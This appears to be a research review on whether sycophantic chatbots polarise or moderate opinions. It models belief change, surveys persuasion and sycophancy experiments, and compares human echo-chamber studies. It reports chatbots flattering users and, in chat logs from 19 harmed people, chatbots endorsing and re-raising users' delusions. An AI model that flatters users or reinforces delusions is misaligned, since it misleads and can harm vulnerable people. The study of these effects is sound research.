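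For the models, this means a chatbot's opinion can depend on the conversation so far as well as on the user's current view. Suppose Nadia asks her chatbot to argue against closing the town centre, hoping it will oppose her as the sceptic used to. It might oppose her firmly at first and then weaken as she answers back. A friend might give way too, but the experiment included no conversations between people for comparison.

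Personalisation seemed to make the chatbot concede more, which is a reason to expect more agreement from a chatbot that remembers its user. But the personalised version also had the user's arguments in advance, so the personal details may not have caused the difference.

### How much agreement do people want?

In the political experiments, people consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. In the experiments on personal conflict, people rated agreeing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality than opposing ones, and were about 13% more inclined to return for similar advice after an agreeing reply.

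The preference for a sycophantic chatbot disappears when the alternative is an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03) than the standard one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use the sycophantic version again, a borderline result. Naveed and Fain's participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but rated the two sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one.

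So people seem to dislike being opposed, but ordinary chatbots may already agree with them as much as they want. This also fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that people preferred the agreeable chatbot, because the neutral chatbot in their study withheld support that an ordinary one would give.

If this is right, companies have a reason to avoid chatbots that openly challenge users, but little reason to make ordinary ones more agreeable. A feedback loop between user satisfaction and chatbot agreement would then tend to stop near today's level of agreement, at least for the average user. The few users who want much more validation could still get it by asking.

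### Why a slanted chatbot can moderate people

The argument-exchange model offers an explanation for the convergence. The standard chatbot gives 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones, which corresponds to the balance of 0.24 worked out earlier. In the model, this moderates anyone whose own reasons are more one-sided. Someone who can think of three reasons for a choice and one against it has a balance of 0.5, and someone who has just read about an unfamiliar task and has two reasons for one option and none for the other has a balance of 1. The chatbot would moderate both of their views.

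Conlon and Schwardmann's data allow a rough estimate of how one-sided their participants were. Across tasks and chatbots, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments reduced the convergence by about 0.011 standard deviations. As an illustration, if that trend continued in a straight line, the convergence would disappear when about 80% of a chatbot's arguments supported the user. That is a balance of 0.6 (80% for minus 20% against). If the model is right, participants therefore had about four reasons for their leaning for every one against it.

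The estimate depends on the model, and the tasks it compares also differ in other ways. Much the same pattern would appear if users expected flattery and discounted it, even with their own reasons evenly balanced. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and both could be true.

The model may also explain why political views moved so little. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare two people who start with the same balance of 0.5. One has thought of four reasons, the other has collected 40 over the years, and each gets eight new ones from a chatbot.

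| Reasons at the start | Standard chatbot (5 for, 3 against) | More sycophantic (6 for, 2 against) | Only supporting reasons (8 for) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 1 against | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 30 for, 10 against | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The first row resembles the decision experiment, where the standard chatbot moderated people's views and the more sycophantic one left them about where they would otherwise have been. The second row resembles the political experiments, where the standard chatbot had no clear effect and a chatbot told to agree had a small effect. The effects in the actual political experiments were smaller than those in the second row, perhaps because most people had already heard much of what a chatbot could tell them about gun control or abortion.

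The two kinds of experiment differ in more than familiarity. Many of the decisions involved real money, while a political rating involves no money and may express loyalty to a group. The political chatbots instructed to agree may also have been more one-sided than the 77% version.

Whether a question is about fact or opinion seems to make less difference. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between objective and subjective tasks, or between moral tasks and others. One task was about a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation, and people don't usually identify with a side on that question as they do on abortion. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity.

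If people average the chatbot's view with their own, opposite-leaning users can move closer together only if the chatbot's gain, g, is below 1. The standard chatbot therefore acted as if its gain was below 1, and the more sycophantic one as if it was mirroring people. The political chatbots instructed to agree acted as if their gain was slightly above 1. A gain of 1.5 looks too high for an ordinary chatbot in a short conversation, although these gains are inferred from how people's views moved, not measured from what the chatbots wrote.

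### The missing comparison with friends

None of these experiments compares talking to a chatbot with talking to a friend, which is the comparison that matters if chatbots replace friends. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, but they only asked people to imagine the conversation with a friend.

Adding the missing group could reverse even the decision experiment's conclusion. Suppose Nadia is at 0.4 and an opponent of the closure is at -0.4, a gap of 0.8. A standard chatbot that closes about a fifth of the gap, as in that experiment, would leave them about 0.63 apart. Now suppose each of them instead spends an evening with friends and gives the friends' average view half the weight.

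| Whom they talk to | Nadia | Opponent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | -0.4 | 0.80 |
| A standard chatbot | 0.32 | -0.32 | about 0.63 |
| The same mixed group of friends (average 0.1) | 0.25 | -0.15 | 0.40 |
| Like-minded friends (averages 0.6 and -0.6) | 0.5 | -0.5 | 1.00 |

One conversation with an agreeable chatbot brings people's views closer together than no conversation would. It leaves them further apart than a shared, mixed circle of friends would, but closer than separate circles of supporters and opponents would.

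The like-minded circles may be the more realistic comparison in politics. Kim and colleagues treat talking with someone from one's own party who agrees as the normal case, because people mostly discuss politics with those who share their views. A friend may be more likely to disagree about personal conflicts and practical decisions.

Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to discuss the same question with a chatbot, a friend they had chosen in advance, both, or nobody.

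## Do the effects build up over repeated conversations?

In chat logs from 19 people who came to harm, users and chatbots seem to reinforce each other's false statements within a long conversation. Trials lasting several weeks have found little sign of effects growing from week to week, and when a chatbot shifts someone's opinion in one sitting, the shift mostly fades within months. But no published trial seems to have followed people's political or factual beliefs over weeks of talking to an agreeable chatbot.

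### What build-up would look like

The models run for many rounds, while most experiments measure one. Suppose each conversation moves Nadia's opinion by k points, and a fraction ρ of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. Her total shift, measured just after a conversation, then approaches

k / (1 - ρ)

In the political experiments, one conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them made people 2.68 points more extreme. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. For illustration, the table assumes that the 2.68-point effect fades at a steady rate, with 40% left after a month.

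| How often Nadia discusses the closure | Share surviving until the next conversation | Total shift she approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 40% | 4.5 points |
| Weekly | 81% | 14 points |
| Daily | 97% | 89 points |

The last row is impossible because Nadia starts at 0.40, only 60 points from the end of the scale. Later conversations must therefore have less effect than the first, perhaps because the chatbot runs out of new reasons.

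Even if every conversation pushes a belief equally hard, this kind of build-up levels off once fading cancels each new push. In a self-reinforcing loop, a larger shift produces a larger push, so the shift should keep growing instead of levelling off early. The user's messages should also predict the chatbot's next ones, and vice versa, and their influence should fade slowly enough to accumulate. A single jump in belief followed by no further change would be evidence against a loop. So would finding that the chatbot's messages don't improve a forecast based on the user's own earlier messages.

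### Long conversations that turned delusional

Dohnány et al. proposed that chatbots and vulnerable users amplify each other's beliefs. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using 390,447 messages from 19 people, a collection of chat logs that Moore and colleagues had already described. Some of the 19 belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them, and others came through media contacts. Ten mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight.

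These users sent an average of about 9,500 messages each. At 3.6 messages a day, the typical ChatGPT user would take more than seven years to send that many.

A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning that the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypothetical statements did not count. By the majority view of three human raters, about a third of the user messages the model flagged were not delusional, and it missed a fifth of those that were. The model did slightly better on chatbot messages. The raters agreed with each other only moderately.

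By these labels, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed delusions. The chatbots' higher rate doesn't show that they introduced the delusions, since a chatbot could keep elaborating on an idea its user had raised.

To separate the directions of influence, Mehta and colleagues modelled the log-odds that the next message would endorse a delusion. For a user's message,

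log-odds = user's baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, z₂ is that of the user's own, and β₁ and β₂ are their strengths. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. Each z follows the rule

z(t) = ρ[z(t-1) + u(t)]

where u(t) counts the new delusional messages from that source, and ρ is now the fraction of influence that survives each turn. The odds in the table are calculated from the published estimates.

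| Direction of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the odds that the next is delusional | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |

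The strengths are more than four times as large for users as for chatbots, but they overstate the difference in influence because much of a user's influence fades before the chatbot replies. For a typical participant with no earlier delusional messages in the conversation, a delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%.

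Half of the chatbot's influence on the user is gone in less than one turn, so Mehta and colleagues' description of it as longer-lasting is true only by comparison. The influence was larger on average mainly because the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages as the users did.

The chatbots' influence on themselves was by far the largest accumulated influence. In about a quarter of their messages, their own earlier statements multiplied the odds of a delusion by at least 7.4, while the same was true of only 3% of users' messages. The models of Nadia leave this effect out. If she dropped her suspicion about the car parks, a real chatbot might bring it up again. Starting a new conversation could then help more than arguing, unless the chatbot remembers the old one.

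To test whether the chatbots influenced their users, Mehta and colleagues removed that influence from the model and fitted it again. The fit became much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom), so the chatbots' messages helped predict what users wrote next, beyond what the users' own history could predict. The statistic is this large partly because there were a huge number of messages, so the 1.7-fold change in the odds is a better guide to the size of the influence.

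This kind of prediction does not prove causation. A sleepless night or a change of subject could affect both sides of a conversation. The labelling program also read the three preceding messages each time, which could have made neighbouring labels more alike than the messages were. An experiment could settle whether the effect is causal, but inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

The model also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so its results are evidence of build-up within conversations but do not show whether beliefs strengthen from one conversation to the next.

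### Nineteen people chosen because of harm

The 19 logs can't show how common delusional spirals are, because a support group could supply the same logs whether one chatbot user in a hundred had a spiral or one in a million. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Someone whose chatbot had talked them out of a strange idea would have had little reason to join the group, and their log would probably not have qualified.

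The selection could also inflate the estimated influence, because people who are unusually responsive to a chatbot are more likely to end up in a sample like this. The average user may respond less. In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore says that the chatbots' enthusiasm can destabilise a user who is "primed for delusion". More than 80% of the chatbot messages in the logs showed signs of sycophancy, but without similar logs from unharmed users, nobody can say whether that is unusual.

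### Learning a bias from an AI

Experiments can show a gradual build-up more safely if the belief is trivial. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias and answered "sad" 65% of the time.

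Fifty new people then judged 300 sets each. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer, and could change theirs. Before they used the program, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they were using it, their first answers were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last, so they had learned the bias and applied it before seeing the program's answer.

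Another 50 people went through the same procedure with answers from other people. They answered "sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, and the figure didn't rise over time. This was partly because the human answers were less biased, so there was less bias to learn. But the label also mattered, since "sad" answers rose from 49.0% to 54.6% when Glickman and Sharot presented human answers as an AI's.

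People changed their answer in 33% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 11% when a person did. This suggests that r, the weight of an AI's word relative to a person's, was roughly 3 on this task. But the participants knew the AI had been trained for the task, and Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect of the supposed source when the advice was personal.

When the AI agreed, people changed their answer 0.3% of the time, compared with 4% in a separate experiment where they judged alone. This fits the idea that agreement makes a view more stable, but the AI probably agreed more often on easy cases, where people had little reason to reconsider.

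This program's bias was fixed, unlike an agreeable chatbot's. Someone who averages their judgement with the program's can drift no further than its 65%, whereas a chatbot that amplifies its user's view expresses a stronger version of it than the user does. The experiment shows that an AI's bias can build up in people over a few hundred judgements, but it didn't test how agreement affects someone who already has a view.

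### Weeks of conversation

The longest test of whether repeated conversations change a political attitude used a chatbot that argued against its users' views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some voters, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, these voters' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after a single openly persuasive conversation.

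The weekly surveys, which asked one question about basic income, showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear growth. Exposure was low, because 40% of users in the stealth group never saw the subject mentioned. But users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to raise it had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and their views shifted no more. This is evidence against the effects simply adding up, at least for brief, passing remarks.

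An agreeable chatbot would face fewer obstacles. The user raises the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to find a way to. Users in the stealth group noticed some bias and became less willing to keep using the chatbot, but users may be less suspicious of a chatbot that takes their side.

Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss personal dilemmas with an agreeable chatbot over three weeks. Participants' certainty after each conversation stayed level or fell slightly during that time. Their greater willingness to ask the AI for advice appeared early and persisted. Of the measures taken after every conversation, only the feeling of being understood by the AI increased. Participants chose from 16 topics and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so any one opinion had little chance to strengthen.

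A month-long study did measure factual judgements, but its chatbot corrected users. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they were using it, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study was small and tested a skill, but it suggests that regular use can change how people judge things on their own, even if the chatbot tells the truth.

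In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) studied 770 Italian adults who had four weekly conversations with chatbots about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, the researchers recorded how far participants felt their opinions had changed and how firmly they still held their initial arguments. The data are public, so other researchers could look for trends. But the chatbots had instructions to point out fallacies in the users' arguments, which is close to the opposite of agreeing.

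Other long trials tracked different outcomes. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people for five days and measured their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used 28 days of conversations to study people's preferences for emotional support.

### How quickly do shifts fade?

Follow-up surveys show more clearly how the effects fade than how they build up. Each row of the table covers an attempt to move people towards a particular position.

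| Who or what argued | Effect at first | Effect later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot favourable to social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks | 60% |
| Chatbot on UK politics (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | set to 100% | measured after one month | 36–42% |
| AI on UK policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 after 5 to 10 months | 14% |
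| People on the same policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 7.3 points | 0.4 after 5 to 10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The last two rows come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), whose human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. Together, the rows suggest that the effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, far below the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different chatbots and issues.

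Some effects last longer than others. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people's moral leanings were still different two weeks after they talked to a chatbot with a fixed moral outlook. The shift towards following moral rules had partly faded, while the shift towards judging acts by their consequences had not measurably changed. Kim and colleagues found only one effect that was still detectable after a month: people who had argued with a chatbot from their own party still saw themselves as further from that party.

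Shifts caused by agreement could fade more slowly than shifts caused by argument, though nobody has tested this. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, when a chatbot argues someone out of their view, both their anchor and their friends pull them back. But if an agreeable chatbot moves Nadia from 0.3 to 0.5 and her anchor is 0.6, only her friends pull her back toward 0.3, and they have less influence if she now talks to them less.

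### Is there a threshold?

None of these studies measured an AI share, a gain or a confidence bound, so their results don't show where the models' thresholds lie. But the estimates from the delusional conversations allow a rough illustration. It assumes that the user and the chatbot take turns, and it ignores random variation by replacing each message with its probability of being delusional.

With the average estimates, the conversation has a single resting point, where about 6% of the user's messages and 12% of the chatbot's are delusional, so a burst of delusion eventually dies down. But the 19 conversation partners differed, and if the chatbot's influence on itself is one standard deviation above the average (1.65 instead of 1.25), there is a second resting point, where about 16% of the user's messages and 92% of the chatbot's are delusional. A conversation that gets close enough to this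 second point tends to stay there.

So a modest difference between users' chatbots could determine whether an episode passes or lasts, much as a small rise in the loop gain does in the model by Ghosh and colleagues. The calculation depends on estimates from people selected because they had been harmed, and real conversations vary randomly, so they could move between the two states.

A threshold would explain why the effects stayed flat in the trials while the logs contain spirals, since the people in the logs used chatbots far more heavily. But the same contrast would appear without a threshold if a few people were much more vulnerable than others. The two explanations would look different in an ordinary user whose AI share on one question slowly rises. If there is a threshold, the user's opinion should barely move for a long time and then move a great deal, rather than shifting a little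 with each increase.

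## Do echo chambers among people behave as the models predict?

Researchers have studied like-minded groups of people for much longer than they have studied chatbots. Their results can test four predictions from the models:

1. Talking with like-minded people makes people more extreme on average. Directional updating predicts this, and so does the argument-exchange model if people hear new reasons for their side. Averaging with equal weights predicts no change in the average.
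2. Losing contact with the other side makes people more extreme than they would have been. All the models predict this, provided the other side was influencing them before.
3. Restoring contact makes people less extreme. In bounded-confidence models, this happens only if the other side is still within range.
4. Views beyond a certain distance have no effect. Only bounded-confidence models with a sharp cutoff predict this.

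Talking with like-minded people seems to make political opinions more extreme, but it can also make factual estimates more accurate. Experiments that changed what people saw on Facebook barely affected their opinions, though Facebook is only a small part of what influences most people.

### Half an hour among allies

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. But every group was like-minded, so the experiment can't separate the effect of like-minded company from the effect of discussing politics at all.

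Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, added the missing comparison. In late 2021, 724 supporters of Britain's Labour and Conservative parties joined video calls and watched a short film about a government plan to tighten the asylum rules. Most then discussed the plan for 30 minutes in groups of six to eight. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group from their own party or one split evenly between the two. A small number watched the film but had no discussion.

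Everyone rated the plan from 0 to 10 before and after the call. Before it, Conservatives gave the plan an average of 7.8 and Labour supporters 2.2. The table shows how much further the like-minded groups moved towards their own side's end of the scale than the other groups did. The last column is calculated from the estimates in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*.

| Party | Compared with mixed groups | Compared with no discussion |
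|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.54 points | 0.69 points |
| Labour | 0.65 points | 0.89 points |

These are large effects for half an hour with strangers. On a scale where a completely extreme opinion is 100 points, the last column comes to about 14 points for Conservatives and 18 for Labour supporters. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, a chatbot that agreed with people made them 2.68 points more extreme than a conversation about pets did.

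The gap between these results may have little to do with the difference between people and chatbots. About a quarter of the British participants had heard nothing about the asylum plan before the study, while most Americans have heard a great deal about gun control. The group without a discussion was also small, so the last column is less certain than the one before it. Hobolt and colleagues measured opinions straight after the call, so their results don't show how long the shift lasted.

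### Why allies push one another outwards

One of psychologists' two main explanations for group polarization is that like-minded people pick up new arguments from one another, which is the process in Mäs and Flache's model.

The second is social comparison. People want the group to think well of them, so they adjust their views to match what the group seems to value. Someone who considers herself a keen supporter may find that others are keener, and take a stronger position to keep her standing. Hobolt and colleagues describe a similar pressure to conform, in which a group rewards members for expressing views that reinforce the majority's.

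Agreement alone may also make views more extreme. Robert Baron and colleagues reported in 1996 that people's views became more extreme merely because they learned that others shared them. Directional updating, unlike averaging, can explain this. Agreement alone is also the explanation that best fits a mirroring chatbot, which adds no reasons and has no social standing for the user to compete with.

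The averaging models can produce a similar result if some people are more stubborn than others. Suppose three supporters of closing the town centre are at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so their average is 0.5. (These numbers are invented, as are those in other examples below.) If each moves halfway to the average, they end up at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.7, and the average stays at 0.5. But if only the keenest supporter refuses to move, the average rises to 0.57. If only the mildest refuses, it falls to 0.45.

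If people average their beliefs with those of others, a like-minded group can become more or less extreme, depending on who is most stubborn. In politics that may be the people with strong views, while on a question of fact it may be those who know the answer.

### Like-minded groups that became more accurate

Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola tested like-minded groups on questions of fact. According to Penn Today's *Echo chambers may not be as dangerous as you think*, they put people in groups of only Democrats or only Republicans and asked questions with a political slant, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Participants could then revise their answers in light of their group's. They saw their group's average estimate, according to *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2023), which repeats the design with language models playing the partisans.

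After this exchange, individual answers were 35% more accurate. Democrats and Republicans also ended up closer together, although neither side had seen the other's answers. Averaging models predict this if the better-informed people on each side stick to their answers, since both groups then move towards the correct answers.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in Colorado and England, because the groups did different things. Becker and colleagues' participants exchanged numbers, not reasons, so nobody could pick up a new argument, and they had little to gain from sounding committed. The two main causes of group polarization were therefore mostly absent, and the groups didn't polarize. The participants also had a motive to be accurate, which Becker called an important factor, according to Penn Today. A group that wanted to stir up controversy might behave differently.

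The rules of a discussion matter too. Hobolt and colleagues cite studies in which like-minded groups became less extreme after talking under rules that encouraged respect and openness to other opinions. In England, by contrast, the facilitators mostly stayed out of the conversation. Talking with like-minded people therefore doesn't always make people more extreme, even on political questions. It seems to do so when people exchange reasons freely and nobody is responsible for arguing the other side.

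### Losing contact with the other side

This prediction would be hard to test directly, because researchers would have to cut people off from those who disagree with them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) chose to reduce the amount of like-minded content people saw, because even increasing it might have done harm.

Surveys can show only that isolation and polarization are correlated. In a 2021 survey of British adults, Hobolt and colleagues measured affective polarization by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party, from 0 to 100, and subtracting the rating for the other party from the rating for their own. Conservatives who thought almost all their closest friends had voted Conservative scored over 20 points higher than those with an even mixture of friends. But people who dislike the other party may avoid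 making friends with its voters, or lose the friends they have among them.

In the experiment, affective polarization ended up about 5 points higher in the like-minded groups than in the mixed ones. The difference was larger in the survey, perhaps because the effects of company build up over years or because people choose friends who already agree with them. Both are probably true to some extent, but the data can't separate them.

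*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) comes closest to a field test. In early 2018, Levy offered American Facebook users subscriptions to up to four liberal or four conservative news outlets, so some people received offers from their own side and others from the opposing side. A control group received no offers. After about two months, the offers from people's own side had not clearly made them more hostile to the other party. But giving people more news from their own side is different from removing opposing voices, and people in the control group were more likely to complete the final survey, which weakens the comparison.

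### Restoring contact

Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment with 23,377 American Facebook users for three months around the 2020 presidential election. For a randomly chosen half, Facebook ranked all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning lower. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

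The change had no measurable effect on any of eight main attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarization. The study was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues also tested 272 effects within subgroups, such as people with extreme views or people who had seen mostly like-minded content. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

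This is strong evidence that the treatment did very little, but weaker evidence about echo chambers in general, because the treatment was smaller than it sounds. Opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9% of what people saw, and sources that leaned neither way gained even more. Most of the content also had nothing to do with politics. The average person saw 143 like-minded items a day in the control group and 92 in the treatment group. If about 7% of these were political, as for the typical American user, the treatment removed only three or four like-minded political items a day.

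Averaging predicts a tiny effect from a change like this. Suppose like-minded sources stand at 0.6 on average, opposing ones at -0.6 and the rest at 0. The treatment then moves the average of the feed from 0.20 to 0.05. Someone with an anchor weight of 0.2 who gets 5% of their social influence from Facebook would become less extreme by

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.006

If extremity has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the population, the predicted effect is 0.02 standard deviations, far too small for the study to rule out. Facebook would need to supply about 30% of the influence on people's political views for the predicted effect to reach 0.12 standard deviations. So the experiment contradicts the idea that Facebook feeds dominate people's opinions, but it doesn't contradict averaging.

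The same calculation limits what we can learn about chatbots from the experiment. The experiment is reassuring about a source with a share of 0.05, the value suggested earlier for a typical user's chatbot, but we can infer little from it about a source with a share of 0.8 on one question.

Levy's experiment changed a smaller part of the feed, but the change targeted political news. Of 37,494 people who completed the first survey, 17,635 completed the last one. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Among people who accepted, Levy estimates that opposing outlets, compared with friendly ones, lowered hostility to the other party by 0.06 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 0.96 points out of 100. That gap grew by 3.8 to 10.5 points in the United States from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents are counted,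 so the effect is small but not trivial.

People's political opinions didn't measurably change, even though they visited the opposing outlets' websites. But Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from the opposing outlets they had subscribed to than from friendly ones, which weakened the treatment.

More exposure to opposing news may be enough to change opinions. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla ran a field experiment in which regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, watched its rival CNN. Sustained viewing changed their knowledge and opinions, at least on the issues CNN covered. This fits the argument-exchange model well, since people can take in new reasons only on subjects that somebody raises.

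Conversation seems to change feelings more than a feed does. In the English experiment, people in mixed groups became 3.2 points less polarized in their feelings about the parties, while those in like-minded groups became 2.0 points more polarized. Thirty minutes of talk therefore produced a gap of about 5 points, compared with about 1 point on a similar measure after two months of subscriptions. The comparison is rough, because Hobolt and colleagues measured feelings right after the discussions and the effect was consistent only among Labour supporters.

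People in the mixed groups did not become more moderate about the asylum plan than people who had no discussion. Conservatives' ratings were 0.15 points closer to their own side's end of the scale, and Labour supporters' were 0.24 points closer to theirs, but neither difference was statistically significant. Meeting opponents improved people's feelings about the other party but did not clearly change their views on the policy. If Nadia had dinner with the sceptic, she might like him more afterwards and still want to close the town centre.

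### Views from far away

In the best-known field experiment on exposure to very distant views, Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) had Democrats and Republicans follow automated Twitter accounts that shared messages from the other side. After a month, Republicans who had followed a liberal account were more conservative than before. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

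Only one party clearly moved away from the distant views, which fits neither the idea that such views have no effect nor the idea that they always drive people away. A result for one party is not much evidence for a general rule, and the laboratory experiments described earlier mostly found people moving towards distant opinions.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with the one on Facebook, where opposing news reduced hostility. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bail and colleagues measured policy opinions, while Levy's effect was on feelings about the parties. The sources also differed, since Levy used news outlets and the Twitter accounts shared many messages from politicians and other partisan figures. People who see a message from an opposing politician may think about which side they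 are on before they take in any new information.

*Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* suggests that contact with opponents moderates people offline but apparently not online. But the English groups met online and still came to feel more warmly about the other party. Whether people talk to one another or only see one another's posts may matter more than whether they meet online or offline.

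Those groups also offer a rough test of the confidence bound. On the scale from -1 to 1, the average Conservative was at 0.56 and the average Labour supporter at -0.56. That distance of 1.12 is nearly three times the bound of 0.4 used for Nadia. If people ignored anyone that far away, the mixed groups should not have changed how people felt about the other party. But the models' bound applies to opinions, and the mixed groups' opinions stayed close to those of people who had no discussion.

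The table gives a verdict on each prediction. A weak treatment means that an experiment changed too little to show whether the effect exists.

| Prediction | Main treatment | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk among the like-minded raises extremity | 30 minutes of group discussion | 0.5 to 0.7 points out of 10, compared with mixed groups | Supported for political opinions, contradicted for estimates of fact |
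| Losing contact with the other side raises it | Two months of extra news from one's own side | No clear change in hostility | Untested, because nobody lost contact |
| Restoring contact lowers it | Three months of a changed feed, or two months of opposing news | No measurable change in opinions, slightly less hostility after opposing news | Undecided for light exposure (weak treatments), supported for sustained viewing of opposing news |
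| Very distant views have no effect | A month of opposing Twitter accounts | Republicans moved further away | Contradicted as a general rule, but the usual direction is disputed |

### What carries over to a chatbot?

Some of the differences between a chatbot and a group of allies should make the chatbot's effect weaker. A group of eight has reasons its members collected through different lives. A chatbot can list more reasons than any one of them, but it doesn't keep to one side as reliably as a group of allies might. The standard chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested included many objections, so it was more like a group with a slightly biased moderator than like the groups in Colorado.

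Social comparison should also be weaker with a chatbot. Nadia can't lose standing with a program or find that it has marched for the cause more often than she has. Nobody else sees what she types, so she can change her mind without embarrassment. In the English groups, by contrast, the facilitator began by asking each person to give their opinion in front of the others. An amplifying chatbot could still suggest that a stronger view is normal, but Nadia would have no group of people to measure herself against.

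If chatbots have little social influence, their effect on beliefs should depend mainly on the information they give. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings converged more when the chatbot stated more facts. Convergence was unrelated to how long people spent chatting, and the researchers found no evidence that flattery made critical information easier to accept. These patterns across conversations don't come from randomized comparisons, but they fit the argument-exchange model better than the social-comparison model.

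A chatbot that simply agrees with a person could sway her either less or more than a group of people who agree. Suppose each independent person who agrees with Nadia justifies multiplying her odds of being right by 1.2. Seven such people justify multiplying them by 1.2⁷, or about 3.6. Seven replies from a chatbot that mirrors her view should leave her odds unchanged. But if she treats each reply as a fresh opinion, she will raise her odds as much as she would for seven people, and she can do so again the next evening.

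The main reason to expect a stronger effect from a chatbot than from a feed is that a chatbot answers. The average person in Nyhan and colleagues' control group saw 267 items a day, of which perhaps 18 were political, spread over every issue in the news. When Nadia talks to a chatbot about the town centre, every reply is about the town centre and responds to what she has just said. She can also ask it to answer the one objection that bothers her, which a feed might never do. The weak results from Facebook therefore don't set an upper limit on the effect of chatbots.

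People may also find it easy to get around attempts to make a chatbot less agreeable, because it responds to what they ask. When Facebook showed people less from like-minded sources, they became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded items they still saw. Users of a less agreeable chatbot might similarly ask more leading questions. But Nadia can also ask for the best case against the closure and get one immediately, whereas Facebook's algorithm tended not to show people opposing news even when they had subscribed to it.

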